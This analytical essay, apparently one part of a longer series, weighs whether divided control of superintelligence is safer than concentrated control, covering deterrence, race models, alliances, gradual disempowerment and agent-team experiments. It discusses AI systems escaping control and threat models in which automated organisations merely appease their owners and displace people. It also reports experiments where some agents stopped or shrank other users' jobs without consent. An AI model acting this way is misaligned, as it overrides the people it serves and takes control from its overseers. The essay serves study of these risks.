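Nuclear weapons are a more familiar threat. If B can destroy several of A's cities whatever A does, A can't safely conquer B, however clever A's AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might escape this threat through advanced missile defence, new drones or cyberweapons. Fearon, whose theory of bargaining failures explains how rational states end up at war, argues the opposite in his chapter of the Perry World House volume.

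Fearon argues that if an AI could break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, the defender could disconnect them from all outside networks. If it built a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, perhaps by the routes drug traffickers use. A general could also choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, and no intelligence could predict the result without information about the toss. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in command, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's main worry.

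His more general point is that a disarming strike has to work the first time, against a system the attacker can never test. Suppose A attacks B, which has 300 warheads, and the strike destroys each with an independent probability of 99 per cent. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If a missile shield then stops nine in ten of the survivors, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 74 per cent, which still leaves A with a one in four risk of losing at least one city.

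A single fault in the system that sends launch orders could disable all 300 warheads at once, and a superintelligence would presumably look for such a fault. Fearon's defences therefore work best for a state that keeps several independent ways to retaliate. The state would also have to prepare them before it knew what it was defending against.

Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people can't conceive of it, and he doubts the value of trying. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that fear of a disarming strike could make states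 quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear were mistaken.

Fearon is more convincing about known methods, but Rendall and colleagues are right that a list of known methods can't settle the question. If power were divided, nuclear weapons would probably give their owners time. A state with a varied arsenal could fall nine months behind in AI and still be very dangerous to invade.

Nuclear weapons offer limited protection even if they keep working. Companies and private holders have none. A nuclear threat works against invasion, but it is poorly suited to stopping a rival from growing ten times richer, because no single month of that growth would justify a launch.

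### Whether self-interest could stop the race

Rivals who fear both war and loss of control might prefer not to race at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race and argues that they count against racing. It assumes that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in power and a way around nuclear deterrence. It also assumes that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

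If so, they argue, a race brings three dangers. China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. A system able to overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed to build one would leave little time to learn to control it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their country, which would probably end its democracy.

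Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If China can spy on the project, it can copy the results and keep pace, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, the same kind of game as the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then better for a state that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of holding back too. In the earlier stag hunt, that chance had to be more than two in three. The thresholds differ only because the invented payoffs differ, so the argument depends on how much worse a lone victory would be than mutual restraint.

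Their own example shows how a state focused on survival could still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks its project has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, but that China has a 20 per cent chance of building a superintelligence if the United States stops. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will race. An agreement that brought China's chance below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

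Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a moratorium would serve both states' interests. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs everyone C. A pausing state does better than a racing one once C passes a threshold. If the rival is also pausing, the threshold is

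C = (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, W is how much the winner gains over the loser, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If the rival is racing, the threshold is higher, because the pausing state is more likely to lose. With W at 1, so that the winner takes everything, and σ at 0.1, their formulas give these thresholds:

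| | Two equal rivals | Leader with an 80% chance | Follower with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 8.9 | 2.9 | 14.8 |

Two equal rivals both race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, both racing and both pausing are stable, and which one happens depends on trust. If one rival is clearly ahead, it pauses regardless above 3.1 times, and the follower then prefers to pause too, so neither has to trust the other. The near tie between the top American companies in late 2026 would therefore allow a pause even if they thought a catastrophe would be less bad, but would make the pause more dependent on trust.

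More uncertainty also favours a pause, because a state that isn't sure the technology will work gains less by hurrying. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for equal rivals fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues point to polls, expert statements and new safety institutes since 2023 as signs that people increasingly fear a catastrophe. These signs are reasonable evidence of opinion but weaker evidence of what governments would give up. They acknowledge that the model has only two states, which choose once and act as single decision-makers. They expect that adding states would make a pause harder.

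The "pause" in the model doesn't preserve a division of power either. A state that pauses can still win, though more slowly and safely. Even under a moratorium, then, one state wins the race, and when W is 1 the loser is left with nothing.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar recommendation from broader evidence. They think a race would expose the United States to defeat, war and the loss of human control. They assume that an intelligence explosion is possible and that competitors would cut back on safety to win. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, and worry that American talk of a race could start one. They took Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as one sign that it hadn't fully committed to a race, but in November, a month after they wrote, the American government moved to restrict Chinese access again.

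They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman about a ban, since better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want the Soviets to lose control of theirs. The same reasoning applies to methods of aligning AI, though a method that also makes models more useful would be harder to give away.

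### Whether weaker holders could outweigh a leader

If the race continues, weaker holders can still join forces. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that rivals tend to combine against a leader, which would make it hard for anyone to get far enough ahead to dominate. In the running example, an alliance works only if AI improves slowly. This assumes that strengths add up, with B's strength set at 1.

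| Doubling time | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One month | 8 | 1 | 0.016 | 1.02 |

With six-month doubling, the alliance would lose its narrow lead if poor coordination wasted 6 per cent of its strength, and few wartime alliances have wasted so little. With one-month doubling, B would need 448 allies as strong as C to match A.

If A alone speeds up to a four-month doubling time, the alliance loses its advantage after about one month. Sharing technology would help far more than fighting side by side. If B gave C its best model and C had the chips to run it, C's strength would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the alliance would stay ahead of A for six months instead of one. B would have a much stronger C to worry about afterwards, which may be why allies often share technology too late.

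An alliance can make war more likely while it is forming. Under the earlier ratio formula with m = 4, A has a 0.80 chance of beating B if B fights alone, but only a 0.44 chance of beating B and C together. This gives A a reason to attack B before B and C can sign an agreement.

### Which side the weakest holder would choose

C can join either side. Suppose the winning side's members then fight each other until one is left, with the same formula deciding each fight. C is the last one left 3.3 per cent of the time if it sides with B, but only 1.4 per cent if it sides with A, because A would be harder to beat in the later fight. This is the traditional case for a balance of power, and Kenneth Waltz accordingly predicted in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that weaker states would gather on the weaker side.

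The result reverses, and C does better by joining A, if C thinks either partner would be more than about 5 per cent likely to leave it in peace after winning. This is because A and C together would beat B 93 per cent of the time, while B and C would beat A only 56 per cent of the time.

Research on real alliances gives Millidge's argument mixed support. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt studied the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 and found that states joined forces against a danger much more often than they sided with it. But they responded to threat more than to power alone, also considering how near a state was, how well it could attack and how aggressive it seemed. Weak states were more likely to side with the stronger power, especially when they had no useful allies. Randall Schweller added in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that some states join the stronger side to share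 in the gains.

Over longer periods, balancing often fails. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight cases covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, the rivals of the state of Qin tried several times to unite against it, but Qin conquered them one by one and ruled them all by 221 BC.

Jack Levy and William Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that European states often formed coalitions against the strongest land power, which could invade them. They rarely did so against the leading sea power, and more often allied with it, because it mainly wanted trade. A company or country that sells access to the best AI looks more like the sea power. Its customers would have little reason to unite against it while the service was good. By the time it looked threatening, the month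 or so in which an alliance could still outweigh it might have passed.

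## Whether people would keep any influence if the systems stayed at peace

Suppose A, B and C never fight, and none of them overpowers the others. They still compete for customers, chips, energy and allies, and whoever puts more into growth owns a little more of the world each year. A holder is at a disadvantage if it uses resources for other purposes or waits for people to approve its decisions. A peaceful world could therefore still fail the third test of stability, which is whether people keep real influence.

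### How a small difference compounds

Suppose two holders start with equal wealth. One grows by 5 per cent a year, and the other grows by 4 per cent because it spends a fifth of its returns on its citizens. After a century the first has 132 times its original wealth and the second has 51 times, so the second's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to 28 per cent. After two centuries its share is 13 per cent.

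This assumes that spending grows with the holder's wealth, and that assumption makes a large difference. Suppose a holder starts with 100, earns 5 per cent a year and spends 1 in the first year. After that it can either keep spending a fifth of its returns or keep spending 1 a year. The table shows its wealth in each case as a percentage of the wealth of a rival that started with the same amount and spends nothing.

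| Years | Spends a fifth of its returns | Spends a fixed 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 82% |
| 100 | 38% | 80% |
| 200 | 15% | 80% |

A fixed cost lowers the holder's relative position by a fifth and then does almost no further harm. Feeding and housing people is close to a fixed cost, as long as their numbers and expectations don't grow as fast as the economy. Keeping people in charge is probably closer to a continuing burden, because requiring a person to approve decisions slows all of them, however rich the holder becomes. Competition is therefore a greater threat to people's control than to their living standards.

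In the running example, suppose human approvals lengthen A's doubling time from 6 months to 6.6, while B doesn't require any. A loses its three-month lead after 33 months, and ten years after the start B is 2.5 times as capable as A. A can avoid this by dropping the approvals, and B has the same reason never to introduce them.

### People as pensioners

According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom imagines a world with cheap machine substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong property rights. In that world, wages fall to roughly the price of the machine, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Capital, including AI, earns all the income, so people who own capital become very wealthy and the others depend on charity or redistribution.

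The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed about wages. He expected machines to keep making some people more productive, and those people to pay others well to work as therapists, coaches and companions. Even if he is right, such work would give people an income but not much say over what the machines do.

Owners could become poor too if the population grew without limit. If every new mind received resources from a common pool, the minds that copied themselves most would claim most of it, until there was little left for each. Software can copy itself far faster than people can have children. Bostrom suggests making parents provide for their own offspring. The next instalment of Grace's reading group, *Superintelligence 18*, quotes his description of people as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", unable to afford the medicine and technology around them. Grace thought this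 unlikely. She expected people to do quite well if they had some investments, lost little property to theft or clever manoeuvres, and didn't multiply too quickly themselves.

Copying also threatens elections. One reader pointed out that most people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. A society can't easily have all three if a mind can buy a copy of itself. Another reader suggested giving each family of copies one vote, whatever its size. Making copies would then not add votes, but a third reader replied that less efficient families would still have to defend their resources against force, hacking, persuasion and political pressure from more efficient ones.

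Hanson is more optimistic about what would happen to people. *The Age of Em* describes an economy of "ems", software copies of particular human brains. In a question-and-answer piece for MIT IDE, he expected most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans, typically running at 1,000 times human speed for wages that barely cover the cost of existing. All biological humans would have to retire, but collectively they would be rich and quickly get richer.

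A critical review on Econlib (2016) quotes the book's statement that humans are "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments" and calls it bizarre to describe such people as marginalized. This is fair as a remark about living standards, but a comfortable pensioner may have no influence on the company that pays the pension.

The pension also has to last. A typical em, running at 1,000 times human speed, would live through 30,000 years of its own time during one person's thirty-year retirement. No legal system has protected anyone's property for that long. Hanson expects only that ems will leave most of the Earth to humans "at least for a while". AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* includes as open questions whether owning capital would let people influence the future, and what would follow if the owners did no intellectual work themselves.

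### Processes that nobody steers

Bostrom and Hanson mostly worry about what people would own and earn. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a world where people still legally own the companies, but ownership gives them no influence. At first, software advises managers. Then it becomes good enough to replace them, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they no longer need anything from outside the group.

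People get plenty of cheap goods from these companies, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone was harmed. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing because they have stopped using human currencies. Even board members don't know whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone is sure that the companies don't serve people, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life for anyone to close them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

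Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks keep up by automating themselves. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure rewards whoever takes the next step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the rest keep going if one person wanders off, and it hardly matters who is in front. Correcting a single company or AI would therefore not be enough. In the fastest version, three automated organisations are covering the planet with factories and agree to split it into sectors to avoid a conflict. People still die out, even though the organisations stay at peace with each other.

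One reader, who considered the post among the most important on the subject, criticized its stories for assuming that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. The reader argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can object to changes.

The story's ending depends on competition, but also on a failure of alignment. The companies' real objectives are opaque settings that their developers tuned for productive business, and a system that keeps producing while its shareholders run out of water isn't obeying those shareholders. Better alignment would therefore remove part of the danger.

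People might lose some influence even if their systems were perfectly obedient. A board could order its system to stop asking for approval because rivals' systems no longer ask. Each board might wish that nobody had done this and still be unwilling to go back alone. Small errors could then build up unseen. If each generation of the system kept 99 per cent of the weight that the last one gave to its owners' wishes, half of the original weight would be gone after 69 generations. With a new generation every three months, that would take about 17 years.

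*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general case that people would lose influence, one that needs no sudden jump in capability and no plot by the machines. It argues that people keep institutions on their side deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and also because institutions can't run without them. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and an official or soldier can refuse an order. If AI does this work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens because institutions have less to lose by ignoring them.

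Their main historical evidence is the "rentier state", a country whose government relies on income from oil or similar sources and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and have less need to listen to anyone else. The comparison is useful but inconclusive. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found oil. This suggests countries should secure people's rights before the income from AI arrives.

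Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools and wider audiences for their art but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Judging by the table of growth rates, relative disempowerment looks much more likely than absolute, unless people also lose their property.

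Fixing one institution can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen a generous income. The income replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this loss of influence, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

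*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a gap, because the people losing power might interrupt it. Workers who lose their jobs still have votes at first, and a few large countries control most of the companies and chips. How much this helps depends on whether people object while they can still change the outcome. In Critch's story, they are enjoying cheap goods at that point instead of objecting.

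### Law, loyal systems and limits to growth

Law can protect slow actors quite cheaply. In the example of two equal holders growing at 5 and 4 per cent, a yearly transfer of 0.5 per cent of the faster one's wealth would keep their shares equal for ever. Many governments already redistribute far more than that. *Superintelligence 17* quotes another proposal, which is to give all citizens a varied portfolio of shares when they turn 18 and temporarily ban them from selling it, which would make them part owners of whatever replaced their work.

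These measures need an authority over both sides. A government can tax a fast company to support slow citizens, but nobody can tax one rival state to support another. Hanson made a similar point about minimum wages for ems in an interview with Gizmodo. Minimum wages could raise pay, but the places that adopted them might fall behind, and employers would try to evade them with hidden copies. If states agreed on common rules for human oversight, they would face the same problems of trust and inspection as in any other bargain.

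Owners of loyal systems have another defence, because they can pursue growth without giving up their own aims. An owner can tell its AI to reinvest almost everything now and spend the proceeds later, so that its wealth grows nearly as fast as that of a rival that wants only growth. It can also ask the AI to warn it when competition is making every owner worse off, and to look for an agreement with the others. Rich people already get similar help from good lawyers and fund managers.

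People who own neither capital nor a capable system get no such help, so they depend on the owners or on the state. If a few thousand shareholders directed everything through obedient AIs, some people would still be in charge, but most would have lost their influence.

Physical limits on growth could also keep slower-growing holders from falling behind so quickly. One reader of *Superintelligence 17* noted that even a civilisation spreading into space can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time. Between the hundredth and thousandth years of that expansion, a holder that always grew at four-fifths of its rival's rate would fall behind by a factor of 4. If the rival could keep growing at 5 per cent a year over the same period, the factor would be about 5,500. But these limits help the slower holder only if its property is safe, because once there is little new territory to claim,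 the easiest way to grow is to take someone else's.

### Experiments with groups of present-day agents

Two experiments from late 2026 test a narrower claim behind these scenarios, that systems which behave well separately can produce bad results together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

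Teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did, which in practice would mean more deaths. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for the other two. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse in teams.

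Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after controlling for those three behaviours. The AI that labelled the behaviours had to quote evidence, but it knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels. In the recommender task, the same explanation held up consistently for only one model.

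Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was a written safety specification plus a safety lead who could change anyone's code. A company can easily appoint such a lead, but rival companies or states have nobody who could appoint one for all of them.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a setting closer to a world of many holders, because each agent served a different user. They built 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and compared teams of agents against a single coordinator that served every user.

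| Setting and model | Separate agents that can talk | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Opus 5 | 30% of the best possible value | 64% |
| Computing budget, Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue, Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic with scattered information, Opus 5 | 70% of patients handled successfully | 85% |
| Clinic with scattered information, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 93% |

Larger groups did worse at sharing the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs in which agents overrode other users in this way usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario in which they didn't, which is a small example of the pressure that Critch describes.

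The coordinator's advantage doesn't prove that a single controller is better. The coordinator saw every request and had no user of its own to favour, whereas a real ruler might favour some people over others. Separate agents also did much better with clear rules. In the clinic, three added instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. In the group orders and bookings, agents often committed before reading messages from the others. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 runs with a check that made agents read first, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without the check.

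Superintelligent systems would presumably read their messages and notice an untested program, so these mistakes may disappear. But their users' interests would still conflict, and someone would still need to set common rules. The experiments also leave out the gradual changes in the argument, since no team grew at another's expense and no person lost a job, a vote or a share of the economy. They support the claim that a group of systems can produce a bad result even when each one behaves well, but they can't show how quickly people would lose influence.

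Direct measurements would be better evidence of whether people are keeping their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. The second figure could give an earlier warning, because people can lose control of decisions long before their incomes fall.

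## How the dangers compare with those of concentrated control

A single ruler, whether a person, a group or an AI, could end the competition that pushes people out of decisions. It would have no rivals to fight, and it could stop dangerous systems from spreading. But everything would then depend on its aims. Divided power is safer only if the protection people get from having several holders outweighs the wars, races and accidents that come with dividing it.

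### The case for several systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that every new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good future. If a great many systems coexist, about a tenth will side with people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second world, because people might survive with only a minority of the systems as allies, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions. They accept that people could also die as bystanders in a long war between the systems.

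In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann borrows an argument from computer security. seL4, the core of an operating system, keeps the system's parts separate and gives each one only the access it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part can't reach the rest. Duettmann wants people to design institutions and AI systems in the same way, so that no single failure decides everything. She argues that divided power deserves more study, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is safer. The Foresight Institute programme she describes gives $3–5 million a year to such projects, so she has a stake in the subject.

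The comparison favours divided power less than it seems to. The parts of an seL4 computer system stay separate because one small program, mathematically proven to meet its specification, controls them all. Rival states have no equivalent above them, and building one would create the central authority that divided power is meant to avoid.

One reader of Duettmann's post suggested two further advantages. People too weak to defeat either of two superintelligences might still decide which one won by choosing a side. They could also put more trust in a debate between AIs of unrelated design, because those AIs would be less likely to collude. But the reader noted that having more systems raises the chance that one is badly misaligned.

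### Ten systems with a one in ten chance each

If ten systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is aligned (1 − 0.9^10), but only a 7 per cent chance that at least three are. Ten systems are therefore much safer than one if a single aligned system is enough to protect people, and slightly more dangerous if it takes three.

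Adding more systems brings the aligned share closer to 10 per cent. Whether that helps depends on how large a share people need.

| Systems | Chance that at least 5% are aligned | Chance that at least 30% are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 20 | 88% | 1% |
| 100 | 98% | Almost 0 |

The share of systems that must be aligned to protect people depends mostly on the balance between attack and defence. One aligned system might protect a large population against nine hostile ones if defence is easy, but even nine aligned systems might fail to stop a hostile tenth if attack is easy. It also matters which systems are aligned. At least one of A, B and C is aligned in 27 per cent of cases, but if A can overpower the other two, only A's 10 per cent chance of being aligned counts.

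The 65 per cent figure assumes that the systems fail independently, which is doubtful. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo warned that the values of one to ten AI minds could direct a great deal of activity. Millions of copies of one model count as a single system in this calculation. If any flaw in one of the ten systems would also be in the other nine, for instance because their developers used the same training method, the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 10 per cent. If there is an even chance that flaws are shared in this way, the chance that at least one is aligned is 38 per cent.

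A 30 per cent risk of a ruinous war among ten independent systems would also lower the 65 per cent chance to 46 per cent. The risk of war would have to reach about 85 per cent before ten systems were as dangerous as one, provided that one ally is enough. If people need three allies, ten systems are worse than one even with no risk of war.

Competition may also make each system less likely to be aligned. Suppose that haste among rivals cuts each system's chance of being aligned from 10 per cent to 5. The chance that at least one of the ten is aligned is then 40 per cent, or 28 per cent after the same allowance for war. A lone project that used its freedom from rivals to raise its own chance to 30 per cent would be slightly safer.

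Beren Millidge applies the same arithmetic to repeated attempts to build an aligned system. Ten attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, give a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, provided people survive the failures. If each failure has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, the chance of success falls to 46 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being fatal, it falls to 18 per cent. Dividing power makes failures more survivable if other holders can contain a system that goes wrong, but less survivable if one bad system can destroy everything.

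### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

A perfectly obedient AI is only as good as the orders it receives. Seth Herd thinks most people would give good orders if they had absolute power that nobody could take away. He argued this in August 2026 in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, and in a shorter debate on LessWrong with a writer called cousin_it.

The usual objection to concentrated control is that power corrupts. Herd answers that the fight to gain and keep power is what corrupts rulers, and that a ruler whose power was permanently secure would tend to improve.

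1. Most people wish others more good than harm. Herd guesses that fewer than 1 per cent are sadistic towards most others, though such people are more common among the powerful.
2. Past rulers did most of their harm out of greed, fear or ignorance. Under Khrushchev, for example, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later output.
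3. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, no need of anyone's labour and an honest adviser. Making everybody rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing.
4. Over decades or centuries of safety, criticism and good advice, an ordinary person's values would probably become kinder and more consistent.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. The worst case is a cruel person who never changes. A decent ruler might also make a huge moral mistake, such as refusing to recognise that some AIs can suffer, and never correct it. Others might demand worship, erase cultures or want something bizarre. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person because it would dilute the influence of any exceptionally bad member. A group answering to the public would, in Herd's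 view, be much better still.

Herd's historical evidence is thin. He argues that Russian nobles mistreated their serfs mainly for money, but *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* says he learned about the period entirely by asking two AI models. One hostile commenter replied that people who do terrible harm for a small profit are what most of us mean by evil. Removing the profit takes away one reason to harm others, but it doesn't make such people care about their victims.

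In the debate, cousin_it argued that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. Herd replied that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, while a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to take anything from anyone. But people whom a ruler doesn't need may not be safe either. The early United States had little need of Native Americans' labour but destroyed their societies to get their land. Even a ruler with unlimited resources might prefer creating new favourites to looking after existing people.

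They also disagree about whether a ruler's AI adviser would be candid. cousin_it expects rulers to insist on an AI that never questions them, and cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. Herd replies that a superintelligence would flatter its ruler only if told to, and that the ruler would remember giving the order. He concedes in a footnote that people tend to avoid those who ask difficult questions, and so may tell their AI to be agreeable.

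One commenter on the debate made a stronger objection. Herd seems to assume that a ruler who lives long enough will eventually ask for help in becoming a better person. But the ruler might first ask for some other change that removes any wish to improve. Suppose that in any year a ruler has a 2 per cent chance of starting to improve and a 1 per cent chance of losing the wish to improve for ever. Improvement comes first about two times in three. If the chance of losing the wish is 4 per cent instead, improvement comes first only one time in three. More time doesn't help, because the result depends on the ratio between the two chances, and nobody knows what those chances are.

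The same commenter doubted that comfort makes people reflect. People often work hard to improve themselves because they feel something in their lives is wrong, and a ruler could have that feeling removed. The ruler's beliefs would also depend heavily on the AI. An adviser trained by people with one philosophy would keep steering the conversation towards it, and another might steer the ruler towards a religion or an ideology of its own invention.

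Nobody has ever held the kind of power Herd describes, so both sides rely on poor comparisons. His argument gives a reason to doubt that every absolute ruler would be a monster, but it is too weak to support an estimate as high as 90 per cent, and Herd says he is very uncertain.

### What follows if both the AI and the ruler can fail

Herd's estimate applies only after someone has built an AI that obeys. For a single ruler, the next table therefore multiplies the chance that the AI is aligned by the chance that the ruler is good. For ten holders, it keeps the 30 per cent risk of war and assumes that the holders otherwise prevent each other's worst behaviour.

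| Chance that each AI is aligned | One ruler, 95% likely to be good | One ruler, 50% likely to be good | Ten holders, one aligned AI is enough | Ten holders, every AI must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 46% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 48% | 25% | 70% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 86% | 45% | 70% | 24% |

If one aligned AI is enough to protect people, dividing power among ten holders is safer than giving it to a single ruler, even one who is very likely to be good, until each AI has about a 74 per cent chance of being aligned. Above that, the single ruler is safer because the risk of war does more harm than the extra systems prevent. If the ruler is only 50 per cent likely to be good, ten holders are safer however likely each AI is to be aligned.

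The last column reverses the result. If each AI is 90 per cent likely to be aligned, a group of ten has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one misaligned system. If any such system can destroy everyone, each new holder adds to the danger. Herd's view is similar. He writes that he would be undecided between spreading and concentrating power if severe misalignment weren't a concern, and that he leans towards concentration partly because more projects mean more chances to build a disastrous system.

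Herd reaches the opposite conclusion from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, though all three accept that alignment may fail. Herd worries that one misaligned system could harm everyone else, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that a few aligned ones could help people. Which matters more probably depends on the balance between attack and defence among superintelligent systems, which nobody has measured.

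In the debate, cousin_it argued that mass destruction would most likely stay out of reach of small actors, because everyone else's defences improve too. A commenter answered that this is a bet on defence winning against every weapon that small groups can ever build. Cousin_it conceded that someone might invent a weapon that breaks the pattern, but said stronger AIs elsewhere might think of it first and prevent it. Herd and cousin_it would both prefer to either option that nobody built superintelligence, or that developers built one that follows human values at large and doesn't simply obey its owner.

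### How many people should have a say

Spreading power also affects what people eventually do with the future. Forethought studies how the transition to advanced AI might go. Its paper *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of people to share power is roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do.

Part of the reasoning is that very good people are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 wants to use most of the universe's resources for what is truly best, and that one in 10,000 is a rival who wants those resources for something incompatible. Everyone else cares mostly about life near home. The distant resources are then cheap, and the first two groups divide them in proportion to their numbers. With N people in power, the expected share that goes to the best use is

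½ × (1 − 0.9998^N)

If only a few people hold power, probably none of them belongs to either group, and the distant resources go to waste. Adding people helps until it is almost certain that at least one of them belongs to one of the groups. But if some people would destroy everything, adding people eventually does more harm than good. The right-hand column shows the results if one person in 100,000 is willing and able to do this.

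| People in power | Nobody can destroy everything | One in 100,000 would and could |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

With these rates, the best number is about 15,000. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, so it gives this part of the model less weight.

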